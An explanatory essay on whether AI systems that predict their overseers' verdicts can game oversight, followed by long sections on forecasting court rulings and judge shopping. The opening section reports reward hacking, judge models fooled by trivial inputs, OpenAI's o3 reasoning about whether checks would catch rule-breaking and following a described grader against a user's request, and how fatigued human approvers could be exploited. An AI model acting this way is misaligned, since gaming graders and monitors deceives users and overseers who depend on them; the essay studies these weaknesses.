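# When AI systems can predict their overseers' verdicts, does oversight become gameable?

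## What does it mean to predict an overseer, and why could it matter?

Oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of checking what AI systems produce and do. In most cases, an AI system produces a piece of work, such as an answer, a report, some code or a command it is about to run, and an overseer judges it. The system is usually a large language model, a program that generates text, like those behind chatbots. An *overseer*, or evaluator, is any person, panel or program whose verdict decides whether the work is rewarded, approved or blocked. A *verdict* is the overseer's decision on one piece of work, which may be a pass or fail, a score or a ruling.

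Overseers' verdicts affect an AI system at several stages. During training, they shape the system. Before release, test results inform decisions about real-world use, as Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation noted in 2025. In daily use, an overseer may allow or block individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check in the company's programming assistant that lets safe commands run and stops risky ones. Previously, users had to approve commands by hand.

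Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, repeats three stages, which *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes as generate, evaluate and update. The model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, a reward function scores every attempt, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model that learned from whether its final answers were right, with no guidance on the reasoning in between. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

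A program can grade a mathematics answer by comparing it with a key, but essays and legal memos have no key. For these, developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output against a *rubric*, or written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes automatic grading possible where no single signal of correctness exists. To check whether rising scores reflect real improvement, researchers use two graders. The *training judge* supplies the reward, and a stronger *gold judge*, which is not used in training, checks the result. The gold judge's scores are still only an estimate of quality, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) says of its own gold judge.

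*Gaming* means winning a favourable verdict without having the quality the verdict is supposed to certify. Hamin and Edelman found an example in one of their centre's security tests. The test asked models to exploit a particular software flaw, but some crashed the target server instead, and the scoring program accepted this. At least 4.8% of the logged runs succeeded by cheating in this way. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, judges a test's validity by the evaluator's intent, so whether the model meant to cheat doesn't matter for that purpose. *Reward hacking* is gaming that a model learns in training, which raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure.

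### What there is to predict

A system might predict whether a check will happen, who will carry it out, which criteria will apply, or where the overseer will err. All four kinds of prediction appear in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about how people or programs grade or oversee it, beyond the information given in the task. The excerpts come from a version of o3 from before its safety training, so they illustrate the reasoning but do not measure how common it is in products.

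In one test, the instructions forbade the model to use code. It considered whether anyone could tell if it did, and concluded that its tool calls would be visible. In another test, which tempted it to falsify a log, it guessed that the scoring might look for certain keywords. Given an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. It had vaguer ideas about who was watching. It used "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for nearly anything to do with testing. In these tests, it used that name more often than "OpenAI".

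To get bad work approved, the only knowledge that is enough by itself is knowing which errors the overseer will make. If an overseer never passed bad work, a system could know when the inspection would happen, who would conduct it and every line of the rubric, and its bad work would still fail. The best use of that knowledge would be to do the work well. But if an overseer passes any report with a long enough bibliography, a system that knows this can get a bad report approved by lengthening the bibliography, even if it knows nothing else about the overseer.

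Predicting when checks will happen, who will do them and what criteria they will use matters because overseers make more errors in some conditions than in others. If unchecked work is approved by default, all bad work passes during an hour without checks, and a system that can predict that hour can predict when bad work will pass. If one reviewer is laxer than another, a system that can predict who will be on duty can submit its weakest work to the laxer one. Litigants do something similar when they choose the court (*forum shopping*) or the judge (*judge shopping*) they expect to rule in their favour. A published rubric helps a system cheat only where work can meet the criteria without being good.

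In one of Anthropic's tests of its automated approval check, human errors were partly predictable from timing alone. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so the figures may overstate the automated check's advantage. But an agent could use this pattern knowing only how many requests its user had already approved.

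Several defences make an overseer's verdict harder to predict. *Random assignment* means choosing by lot which overseer decides a case, and *rotation* means changing the overseer on a schedule or after a set term. Both make it harder to know who will judge. *Opacity* means keeping the overseer's identity, criteria, timing or past verdicts from those being judged. None of these defences corrects an error that every available overseer shares.

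### How prediction changes an error rate

An overseer's *false-positive rate* is the share of bad work that it wrongly passes. If a reviewer's false-positive rate is 20%, an author who submits bad reports without predicting which ones will pass succeeds 20% of the time.

Suppose the author correctly predicts the reviewer's verdict 80% of the time, and submits only the reports they expect to pass. Of 100 bad reports, the reviewer would pass 20 and fail 80. The author correctly expects 16 of the 20 to pass, but also wrongly expects 16 of the 80 to pass. The author therefore submits 32 reports, and 16 of them (50%) pass. An author who predicted perfectly would submit only the 20 that pass, for a success rate of 100%.

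In general, if *f* is the false-positive rate and *a* the accuracy of the prediction, the share of submissions that succeed is

*af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)).

| Reviewer wrongly passes | Blind submission | 80% accurate prediction | 95% accurate | 99% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of bad reports | 20% | 50% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% | 100% |

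The author has even odds of getting bad work approved exactly when the prediction is as accurate as the reviewer is on bad work. A better reviewer is therefore harder to exploit, but a perfect predictor can still exploit any reviewer whose false-positive rate is above zero.

The arithmetic rests on some assumptions. The author's predictions must be correct 80% of the time both for reports that would pass and for reports that would fail. An author who always predicts failure is also right 80% of the time overall here, but never submits anything. The author must also be able to hold reports back. If the reviewer errs only 1% of the time, even an author who predicts perfectly discards an average of 99 bad reports for each one submitted, which is impractical for a person but may be easy for a program. Most importantly, the reviewer's errors must follow a pattern. If the reviewer passed each bad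 report at random with a 20% chance, no forecast made beforehand could raise the author's success rate above 20%.

Real overseers have error rates of this order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested the approval check on 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the check let 17% through. Judge models also tend to make the kind of error that helps a cheat. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judge models, roughly 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges were wrong answers accepted as correct.

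So an error rate measured on ordinary cases does not hold for cases chosen by someone who foresees the errors. Even a change of cases that isn't meant to exploit the errors can shift the rate a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes tuning a judge model until it agreed with human graders on 80% of a small set. On the full set, which nobody had picked to fool the judge, agreement was 51.9%.

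An author who knows what a judge gets wrong can trigger the error deliberately, which can be far more effective than sifting through a hundred bad reports for the few that pass by luck. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judge models that check answers to mathematics problems. One judge graded a model's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, but when it was given only an opening brace, "{", in place of an answer, it marked the brace correct on 63% of problems. Another judge accepted each of the study's 14 nonsense strings on at most 0.4% of problems, though that result covers only those strings.

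The opposite mistake is also possible. After outside testers attacked Anthropic's approval check with synthetic cases designed to get past it, the company reported a 7% miss rate and warned against treating that as the rate on real traffic.

### From prediction to gaming

Being able to predict a verdict, acting on the prediction, and departing from what the overseer wanted are three separate steps. Discussions of AI oversight often treat them as one, though evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

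A model can reason about its overseers without behaving any worse. In one of the OpenAI tests, a survey about seeking power, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour started high and ended at about the same level. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming does no harm in itself, but it concerns them because a system needs it to evade monitoring.

A model can also act on a prediction by doing exactly what the overseer wanted. The version of o3 that raised concerns about its visible tool calls decided to obey the instruction and leave code alone because it could be monitored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use the term *reward-seeking* for a model's disposition to condition its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, whether the grader is scoring it in training, testing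 it or monitoring it in use. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them. The reward-seeker behaves differently when it believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developer or user wants. In one of the study's tests, a user asked for an odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of o3 from late in training gave an even number.

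That last response departs from the user's request. It would count as successful gaming only if it also received a favourable verdict, and a model may be wrong about which responses do. OpenAI's post describes how a model can correctly recognise a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing the dangerous ones.

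An AI system can also depart from its intended behavior without predicting a verdict. Højmark and colleagues point to an older program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. The program did not represent a grader, and training had reinforced whatever behavior scored points.

### Why courts are a useful comparison

Lawyers were thinking about predictable overseers long before AI systems existed. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American jurist Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. This bad man, who resembles the author with a drawer full of bad reports, cares only about the consequences that legal knowledge lets him predict.

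Courts also provide evidence that a field as young as AI research lacks. Court records go back generations, and in many countries the judges' names are public, so anyone can compare one judge's rulings with another's. The parties have money or liberty at stake, so they have a strong reason to use a prediction if they have one.

The comparison with courts is weaker because it is harder to tell whether a court's verdict was right. A researcher can check a model's arithmetic against an answer key, but most lawsuits have no answer key. Court records can show that parties predict judges and choose among them, but they can seldom show gaming, which requires that the winner deserved to lose.

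Scale is a larger difference, because an AI system may face the same evaluator millions of times, while even a frequent litigant appears before a given judge only a limited number of times. The modest academic experiment in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) produced 1,280 attempts for grading at each training step, or 640,000 over 500 steps.

The verdicts also change the AI system itself. In training, each batch of verdicts alters the model, so it can drift towards an overseer's errors without ever predicting them, whereas a litigant who loses a case has to work out what went wrong. In an experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a judge model at first accepted 65% of a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and 91% after that model had trained against the judge's verdicts.

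## How well can judges' decisions be predicted?

Holmes's "bad man" wants to know in advance what a court will do. Researchers have tested such forecasts for decades, most often on the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices mainly decide whether to uphold or overturn a lower court's ruling.

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Ruger, Kim and colleagues compared two forecasts for every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, both made before the hearing. One came from legal specialists and the other from a classification tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, fitted to 628 earlier cases. The tree used six general facts about a case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party had appealed, and nothing from the text of the briefs. The tree got 75% of the outcomes right, and the specialists got 59%.

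These scores should be compared with a baseline of about 63%, which a forecaster would get by always guessing "overturn" (Zambrano, 2025, *The Judge Variable*). The baseline is this high because the Court chooses which appeals to hear and tends to take those it has some reason to allow. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) applied one model to cases from 1816 to 2015, letting it learn only from terms before the one it was predicting. The model got about 70% of 28,000 outcomes and about 72% of 240,000 individual votes right. Over the last century of that period, it beat the best simple guessing rule by nearly five points. The same three researchers reached a higher accuracy, about 81% over some 450 cases, by pooling the guesses of players in an online forecasting game.

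Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used the words and phrases in 584 cases to predict whether the court had found that a state violated someone's rights. Half of the cases had ended in such a finding, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their program was right 79% of the time. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, predicted US asylum rulings with 80% accuracy using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality.

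### Forecasting and reading off the answer

The European and asylum scores are similar but measure different things. An asylum applicant's nationality and judge are known on the day the case opens. The European program used the court's published judgments, which judges wrote after deciding, and judges tend to select and word the facts to support their result. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions*, argued that much of the field has this problem. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) therefore distinguished forecasting a ruling, which is the only one of these tasks useful to a litigant, from identifying or categorising the outcome of a ruling that a court has already written up.

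In an extreme example, programs that read the decisions of France's highest civil and criminal court have scored 97% to 99% at predicting the outcomes. But Zambrano explains that the court introduces the appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it rejects an appeal and a slightly different phrase when it allows one, so a program can get the answer from the phrasing without learning any law.

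When Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) trained programs on European documents that predated the judgment, performance fell. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) caution in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that leakage may explain only part of the fall. The early documents lacked the wording that gave away the outcome, but they may also have lacked facts that the judges later relied on.

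Watson and colleagues tried to measure the giveaways directly, using 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals. A simple classifier had to say whether the claimant had won, lost or got some other result. It read short summaries that a language model had made from the published decisions, under instructions to leave the outcome out. They scored it by F1, which combines two quantities for each possible outcome. *Precision* is the share of the program's predictions of that outcome that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases with that outcome that it catches. Then

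F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and averaging over the outcomes gives a rare outcome as much weight as a common one.

The classifier scored 62, while doctoral students in employment law scored about 51 from the same summaries. Watson and colleagues then restricted the classifier to 200 phrases that a language model had flagged as giving the result away, such as "claimant failed to", and it still scored 56. When they removed those phrases and retrained it, it scored just under 62. The phrases were therefore almost enough to match the original score, but they weren't necessary for it.

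Both parts of that finding are less certain than they seem. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model's flags on only 53% of them. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to name a type of claim rather than a result, so some of the 56 may reflect legitimate information. And deleting 200 phrases doesn't change which facts the tribunal chose to include, a choice it made when it already knew how the case had ended.

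The Supreme Court studies do better on this test. Ruger and colleagues' forecasts fully pass it because they were recorded before the hearings. Katz and colleagues designed their model to forecast, but it used a database in which experts had described the cases after the decisions. That hardly matters for a fact like the court of origin, but could matter more for a judgement about what the case was about. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's well-known result fails as a forecast because their method needs the votes of the other eight justices in the same case, which aren't available beforehand. It predicted 83% of individual justices' votes without using the content of the case, as Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) describe in *DRAssist*.

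The largest study to make true forecasts is *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. The researchers made a new forecast at every filing, using only what was on the record by then. They cut off each case's record before the filing that revealed its outcome, and calculated judges' and law firms' win rates only from cases that had closed before the case being forecast began. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

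The model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, and 61% of its forecasts were right. Always guessing a loss, the most common result, would have been right in about 44% of the whole sample. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability were much more accurate, at 95–97%. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful signal. More detailed information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in cases that were already predictable but added little in the others. The model would therefore have been least useful to litigants with close cases, who have the most to gain from knowing the judge's habits.

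### One judge's record against everyone's

Lera and colleagues gave their model the judge's record as one input among many. Zambrano set out to isolate it, using French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors that a judge may consider but does not rank them, which gives individual judges a lot of discretion.

The data cover 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Thirteen presiding judges had each ruled on more than 300 children. Zambrano trained a separate "specialist" model on each of these judges' past rulings, and one "generalist" model on the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges. Each model predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both. Because France makes it a crime to profile named judges, Zambrano gave each judge a code name.

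F1 is a sensible measure here because the outcomes are lopsided. Mothers won 67% of the rulings, so a program that always answered "mother" would be right that often but have an average F1 of only 27. The best specialist scored 92.85 and the generalist 82.63.

That ten-point difference exaggerates the value of knowing the judge. The 92.85 is for one judge, code-named Orillon, and is based on 63 test rulings, of which the model predicted 60 correctly. Zambrano tried three learning algorithms in two runs each, producing 78 specialist scores that ranged from 72 to 93. The highest of 78 scores on small samples is bound to be partly luck. In the other run, which balanced the training data differently, the same algorithm scored 86.5 on Orillon's rulings. The generalist's 82.63 came from 2,376 rulings by other judges, so the two models were tested on different cases.

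Zambrano also ran a fairer comparison, in which the generalist predicted the same test rulings as each specialist. Averaging the published scores over the thirteen judges gives these results:

| Learning algorithm | Specialists' average F1 | Generalist's average F1 on the same rulings | Judges for whom the specialist did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.7 | 78.8 | 9 of 13 |
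| Support vector classifier | 83.3 | 77.5 | 9 of 13 |

The advantage shrinks to between three and six points. With the algorithm that produced the 92.85, the generalist predicted Orillon's rulings better than the specialist did in this comparison, by 88.6 to 86.5. The specialists' lead is still impressive given that each learned from a few hundred rulings and the generalist from thousands.

Even three to six points may be an overestimate. A case with two children produces two rulings, and siblings usually end up in the same home. Zambrano does not mention keeping siblings together when dividing the data, and each test set is exactly a fifth of a judge's rulings, rounded up, which is what splitting ruling by ruling would produce. If the data were split that way, a specialist sometimes trained on one child's ruling and was tested on a sibling's, while the generalist had seen neither. Watson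 and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all claims from one judgment on the same side of the split.

Some of what a specialist model learns may also reflect the court rather than the judge. Two of the thirteen judges, Dacrons and Echevin, sat at Caen. With the random forest, Dacrons's model scored 86.6 on Echevin's rulings, compared with 87.0 for Echevin's own model, and Echevin's model scored slightly higher than Dacrons's own model on Dacrons's rulings. This is only one pair, and Echevin also sat at Lyon, but local habits and local families would help a specialist model predict rulings, just as a judge's character would.

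The study is mostly sound as a forecast. A language model took the facts from the published decisions, including whether each parent was "fit", which can be the judge's conclusion rather than something known beforehand. But removing the facts about parents' behaviour barely changed the scores. The most important facts were what each parent had asked for and what the child wanted, and the parents' requests, at least, exist before any ruling. Removing this group lowered the generalist's score by about 18 points, several times what the judge's identity added.

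### Language models as forecasters

With a language model, the outcome can also leak through the training data. Even if a researcher gives the model only documents from before the decision, its training data may include the decision or a newspaper report of it.

One way to check whether a model is recalling rulings is to compare its performance on those from before and after the end of its training data. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of tests built from court registries, includes this comparison and finds no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen. This limits how much memory could have contributed but doesn't rule it out. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes another method, for forecasting questions in general, in which the model is told to list every fact it uses with the date it became public, and to leave out anything later than a cutoff. This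 method relies on the model to date its own knowledge correctly.

Prediction is harder to test on famous cases because models may recall the rulings. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent language models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and asked each model for a yes or no answer to the central legal question. With no information about any justice, the models matched the Court's ruling 91% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched 57%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to recall.

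They designed their main test so that remembering the ruling could not help. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent, which answered the question in opposite ways, and each model had to predict both justices' answers. Without a profile of the justice, the model received identical information for both predictions, so it scored 50% however well it remembered the result. The researchers then added a profile, with the name removed, that used the justice's earlier opinions to place the justice on fourteen scales, such as whether to read a law by its text or by its purpose.

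With the profile, average accuracy rose from 50% to 62%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. The models became much better at predicting dissenters and somewhat worse at predicting the majority. Politics did not account for most of the gain, since the improvement was still about ten points in a variant of the test that omitted the scale closest to political ideology.

A lawyer preparing a case could use that, but the test has two weaknesses. A model might recognise a justice from the profile and remember the vote, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected cases on which the justices had split, where a justice's outlook should matter most, so the 12-point gain is weak evidence about the many cases that the Court decides unanimously.

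Without a profile, an older model did badly at predicting how judges would react to the details of a case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how many of 25 US federal judges would uphold a conviction in four versions of the same appeal. It answered 18 for three versions and 17 for the fourth. In an earlier experiment, real judges had decided the same four versions, and the share who upheld the conviction was about 40% in one version and 100% in another.

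### Is an AI judge easier to predict?

The same experiment has been run with both human judges and a language model. Spamann and Klöhn first ran it with 31 US federal judges, who each decided an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, which should make no legal difference, and whether a precedent favoured upholding or overturning the conviction. Posner and Saran later had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times.

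When precedent favoured upholding the conviction of the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while about 60% of the judges overturned it. Across all versions, the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the contemptuous defendant, and precedent had no measurable effect on them. The defendant's character had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, but a precedent for overturning lowered its rate of upholding by 22 points.

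Each version had only about eight judges, and they could lawfully depart from the precedent. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have removed the hints about character. Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models, some of which could read everything, and a few of these responded to the defendant's character. In 12 of the 14 repeats, though, the model's decisions were closer to those of law students, who had also followed precedent, than to the judges'.

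GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the human judges did, but it did not always follow it. The published figures imply that it upheld the conviction about 98% of the time when precedent favoured doing so, and about 76% of the time when precedent favoured the opposite. The best forecast was therefore "uphold" in every version, which would have been right about 87% of the time for GPT-4o and 75% for the human judges. On this evidence, GPT-4o was somewhat easier to predict, but more because it tended to uphold convictions than because it followed precedent.

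A more important difference is that litigants can test their arguments on an AI judge before the real hearing, which they can't do with a human judge. Posner and Saran note that the same model with the same instructions, settings and seed (a number that fixes its random choices) should give the same output. Anyone with access to all four could submit a case privately, see the ruling, and revise the argument.

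Predictions of an AI judge's decisions are less reliable when its exact set-up is unknown. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar rather than rule as a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. A later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, followed precedent at one randomness setting and went against it at another.

Replacing one AI judge with another may still change verdicts less than replacing one human judge with another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 language models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and their votes clustered more tightly than the justices' votes did. Some of that agreement could arise because the models memorized the same rulings, since Zheng and colleagues' models so often gave the Court's actual answer.

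### What the judge's identity adds

Choosing a judge helps a litigant only if judges would decide the same case differently and the litigant can predict how. A forecast based on the law and the facts can help a litigant decide whether to sue or settle, but not which judge to choose, because it would be the same for every judge.

In the French appeals, most of what the models could predict came from the case rather than the judge. The generalist model had no information about the individual judge and still scored between 77 and 79 on average. Adding the judge's own record raised the score by six points at most. Lera and colleagues' results also suggest that the judge plays a modest role in ordinary lawsuits.

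Asylum rulings seem to depend more on who decides. Besides Dunn and colleagues' 80%, Zambrano summarises a 2025 study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, whose models predicted outcomes better from the judge's identity and the hearing date than from the legal grounds of the claim. Barale and colleagues also compared three judges who often granted asylum with three who rarely or never did, and found that vulnerable applicants fared much better before the first three. But the two groups of judges heard different mixes of applicants, so the comparison cannot show how much a different judge would have changed the same person's chances.

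A similar doubt applies to predictions of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) predicted 65% of its outcomes from the judges' surnames alone, compared with 50% for guessing. But the judge elected for the accused state normally sits on the case, so the surnames also identify the accused country.

The war-crimes experiment removes this difficulty, because judges who received the same version had identical papers. They still split over the remorseful defendant, so a defendant who knew which judges would overturn the conviction would have gained a great deal by choosing one of them. But each judge decided only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the split came from lasting differences between the judges, which a litigant could learn from past rulings, or whether the same judges might have divided differently on another day.

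## What do litigants do when they can predict the judge?

Knowing how each judge tends to rule helps a litigant most when the litigant can also choose the judge, as plaintiffs in US federal courts sometimes can. Federal law lets each of the 94 trial districts decide how to assign cases to its judges, and most do so at random. But the larger districts contain several divisions, and *Get in, Litigants* (Nair, 2025) describes divisions in Texas that send all or nearly all of their cases to one judge. A plaintiff who files there has in effect chosen the judge.

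Plaintiffs suing the federal government once needed a connection to the division where they filed. Congress dropped that requirement in 1988, according to the Brennan Center's *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025), and only some districts still impose it themselves.

Judge shopping lets litigants know who will decide their case, whereas forum shopping, or choosing the court, usually leaves some doubt. When Hawaii challenged President Trump's travel ban in its local federal court, for example, it had a 50% chance of drawing a Republican appointee, by Nair's count.

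### Patent suits in Waco

Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became the only federal district judge in Waco, Texas, in 2018. Plaintiffs had filed five patent cases there in the previous two years. In his first three years they filed more than 2,000, nearly a quarter of the national total, as Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) report in *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* Albright had encouraged patent owners to sue in his court, speaking at patent conferences and on law firms' webcasts.

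Albright's appeal to patent plaintiffs was mostly procedural. He set fast schedules, was reluctant to move cases to other courts, and seldom ended cases early. Most patent cases settle, and a defendant who faces a quick, expensive route to trial has a reason to settle for more. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) argues that plaintiffs outside patent law also choose judges for their procedures, not only for their views. A plaintiff who chooses a judge for procedure needs to know how the judge will run the case, but doesn't need to predict the final verdict.

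### Judges who compete for cases

Litigants learn and exploit judges' habits, but Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that judges also adapt to litigants. Some judges want more cases of a certain kind, perhaps for prestige or to bring business to the local economy. Since the plaintiff chooses the court, a judge who wants cases has an incentive to favour plaintiffs. This incentive matters even if only a few judges respond to it, because those few will attract a disproportionate share of the cases.

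Their main example is Marshall, a small town in the Eastern District of Texas. T. John Ward, who became a judge there in 1999, borrowed a set of patent rules from northern California but allowed nine months instead of eighteen for the parties to gather evidence from each other. His successor, Rodney Gilstrap, made defendants ask permission before filing certain motions that could end a case early. Patent suits filed in the district rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 2,500 in 2015, nearly half the national total. Defendants could not choose the court, but they could try to win the town's goodwill. Samsung, a frequent defendant, built an ice rink across the street from the courthouse.

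Klerman and Reilly do not accuse these judges of corruption, and a judge may attract cases by being good at them. A former clerk of Albright's told Bloomberg Law that the judge became a target for being "fair, fast, and efficient". But his record on transfers suggests that efficiency was not the only attraction. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, the appeals court for patent cases overturned Albright's refusals to move a case more than twenty times, using an emergency order meant for exceptional errors. All the other federal appeals courts together used that order once in a dispute over venue. The patent court's greater willingness to use the order may explain part of the gap, but more than twenty such reversals is still a lot for one judge.

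Klerman and Reilly argue that competition between courts is not always harmful. Companies often agree in a contract which court will hear any future dispute. Neither side knows yet whether it will be suing or defending, so both want a court that is competent and fair. New York attracted such contracts with expert judges and streamlined procedures. Competition becomes a problem when one side chooses the court alone. Klerman and Reilly reject the argument that competition for plaintiffs is a useful correction because most courts lean too far towards defendants. They say that their case studies show no such benefit, and that in patent law most commentators already thought owners' rights too strong.

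A judge can also drive cases away. In 2022 the chief judge in Delaware ordered plaintiffs to disclose any outside funding for their lawsuits, which many patent owners dislike revealing. New patent lawsuits there fell by more than 30% over the next five months, though other causes may have contributed.

### Why win rates mislead

Patent owners won 11 of the 21 jury trials Albright held up to May 2023, or 52%. Taken alone, that record shows little favouritism, but a court that strongly favoured patent owners could produce the same figure, for a reason the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out in 1984.

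In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning and compares a trial with a settlement. Suppose $10 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $1.5 million. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 50%, the plaintiff expects to gain $3.5 million from a trial after costs, and the defendant expects to lose $6.5 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no such figure exists. If *p* and *d* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, *J* is the amount at stake and *C* is the two sides' combined trial costs, that happens when

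*p* − *d* > *C* / *J*.

In the example, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. Two sides who can both predict the judge will have similar estimates, so they will settle.

Now suppose the plaintiff files the same case before a judge who both sides know would rule for the plaintiff 90% of the time. Any settlement between $7.5 million and $10.5 million now suits both sides. If they split the difference, the plaintiff receives $9 million instead of $5 million, so the choice of judge is worth $4 million to the plaintiff even though the case settles without a ruling.

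Cases that reach trial tend to be close, and the two sides can read them differently. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 disputes, of which 100 are doubtful. The first judge would clearly favour the plaintiff in 700 and the defendant in 200, and the second would do the reverse. If all the clear cases settle and plaintiffs win half of the doubtful ones, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial is 50% before both judges, even though the first is far better for plaintiffs.

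The evidence from real cases is mixed. Klerman and Lee, reviewing four decades of research in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes, which nearly all models and a large body of evidence support. Most other models don't support the Priest-Klein model's prediction that plaintiffs will win about half of trials, though Chang found strongly suggestive support for the model in about half a million observations from Taiwan. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) reports that settlements and court awards in New York were remarkably similar in size, which could mean that selection there is weak. The paper adds that a generalised version of the Priest-Klein model could also explain the data.

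Win rates can still be somewhat informative. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* argues that differences in how courts decide still affect win rates, though selection weakens the effect. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a study of patent cases filed in 2008 and 2009 in which owners won 45% of the time in the Eastern District of Texas and 26% nationally. If selection had eliminated the effect, the two rates would have been about the same. The gap suggests that owners had a real advantage in the Eastern District, although the mix of cases may also have differed.

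The same effect complicates the forecasting research, because a program trained on published rulings, as Zambrano's was, learns mainly from disputes the parties failed to settle. Its accuracy on those disputes may understate how predictable disputes are in general.

### Challenges to federal policy

Patent owners wanted leverage in settlement talks. States and campaign groups that sue the federal government often want a ruling, and one favourable judge may be enough. Until the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in 2025, a single trial judge could use one to block a policy across the country.

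Texas repeatedly took advantage of predictable judge assignments when it sued the Biden administration. For venue purposes, a state resides everywhere within its borders, so Texas could sue in any of its federal districts. In *Stephen Vladeck Replies to Judge Reed O'Connor on Forum Selection and Judge-Shopping*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck counted 47 such suits. Texas filed 24 of them in single-judge divisions and six more where it had a 95% chance of drawing a particular judge. It filed none in Austin, where the state government is based.

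Two days after President Biden took office, Texas challenged a pause on deportations in court. It filed in Victoria, a small city where the case was certain to go to Judge Drew Tipton, who blocked the pause nationwide. Lawyers seldom openly admit to choosing a judge based on his record, but when Tipton asked in a later case why the state was filing in Victoria, its lawyer replied that it was "because of our experience with you", according to the transcript that Nair quotes.

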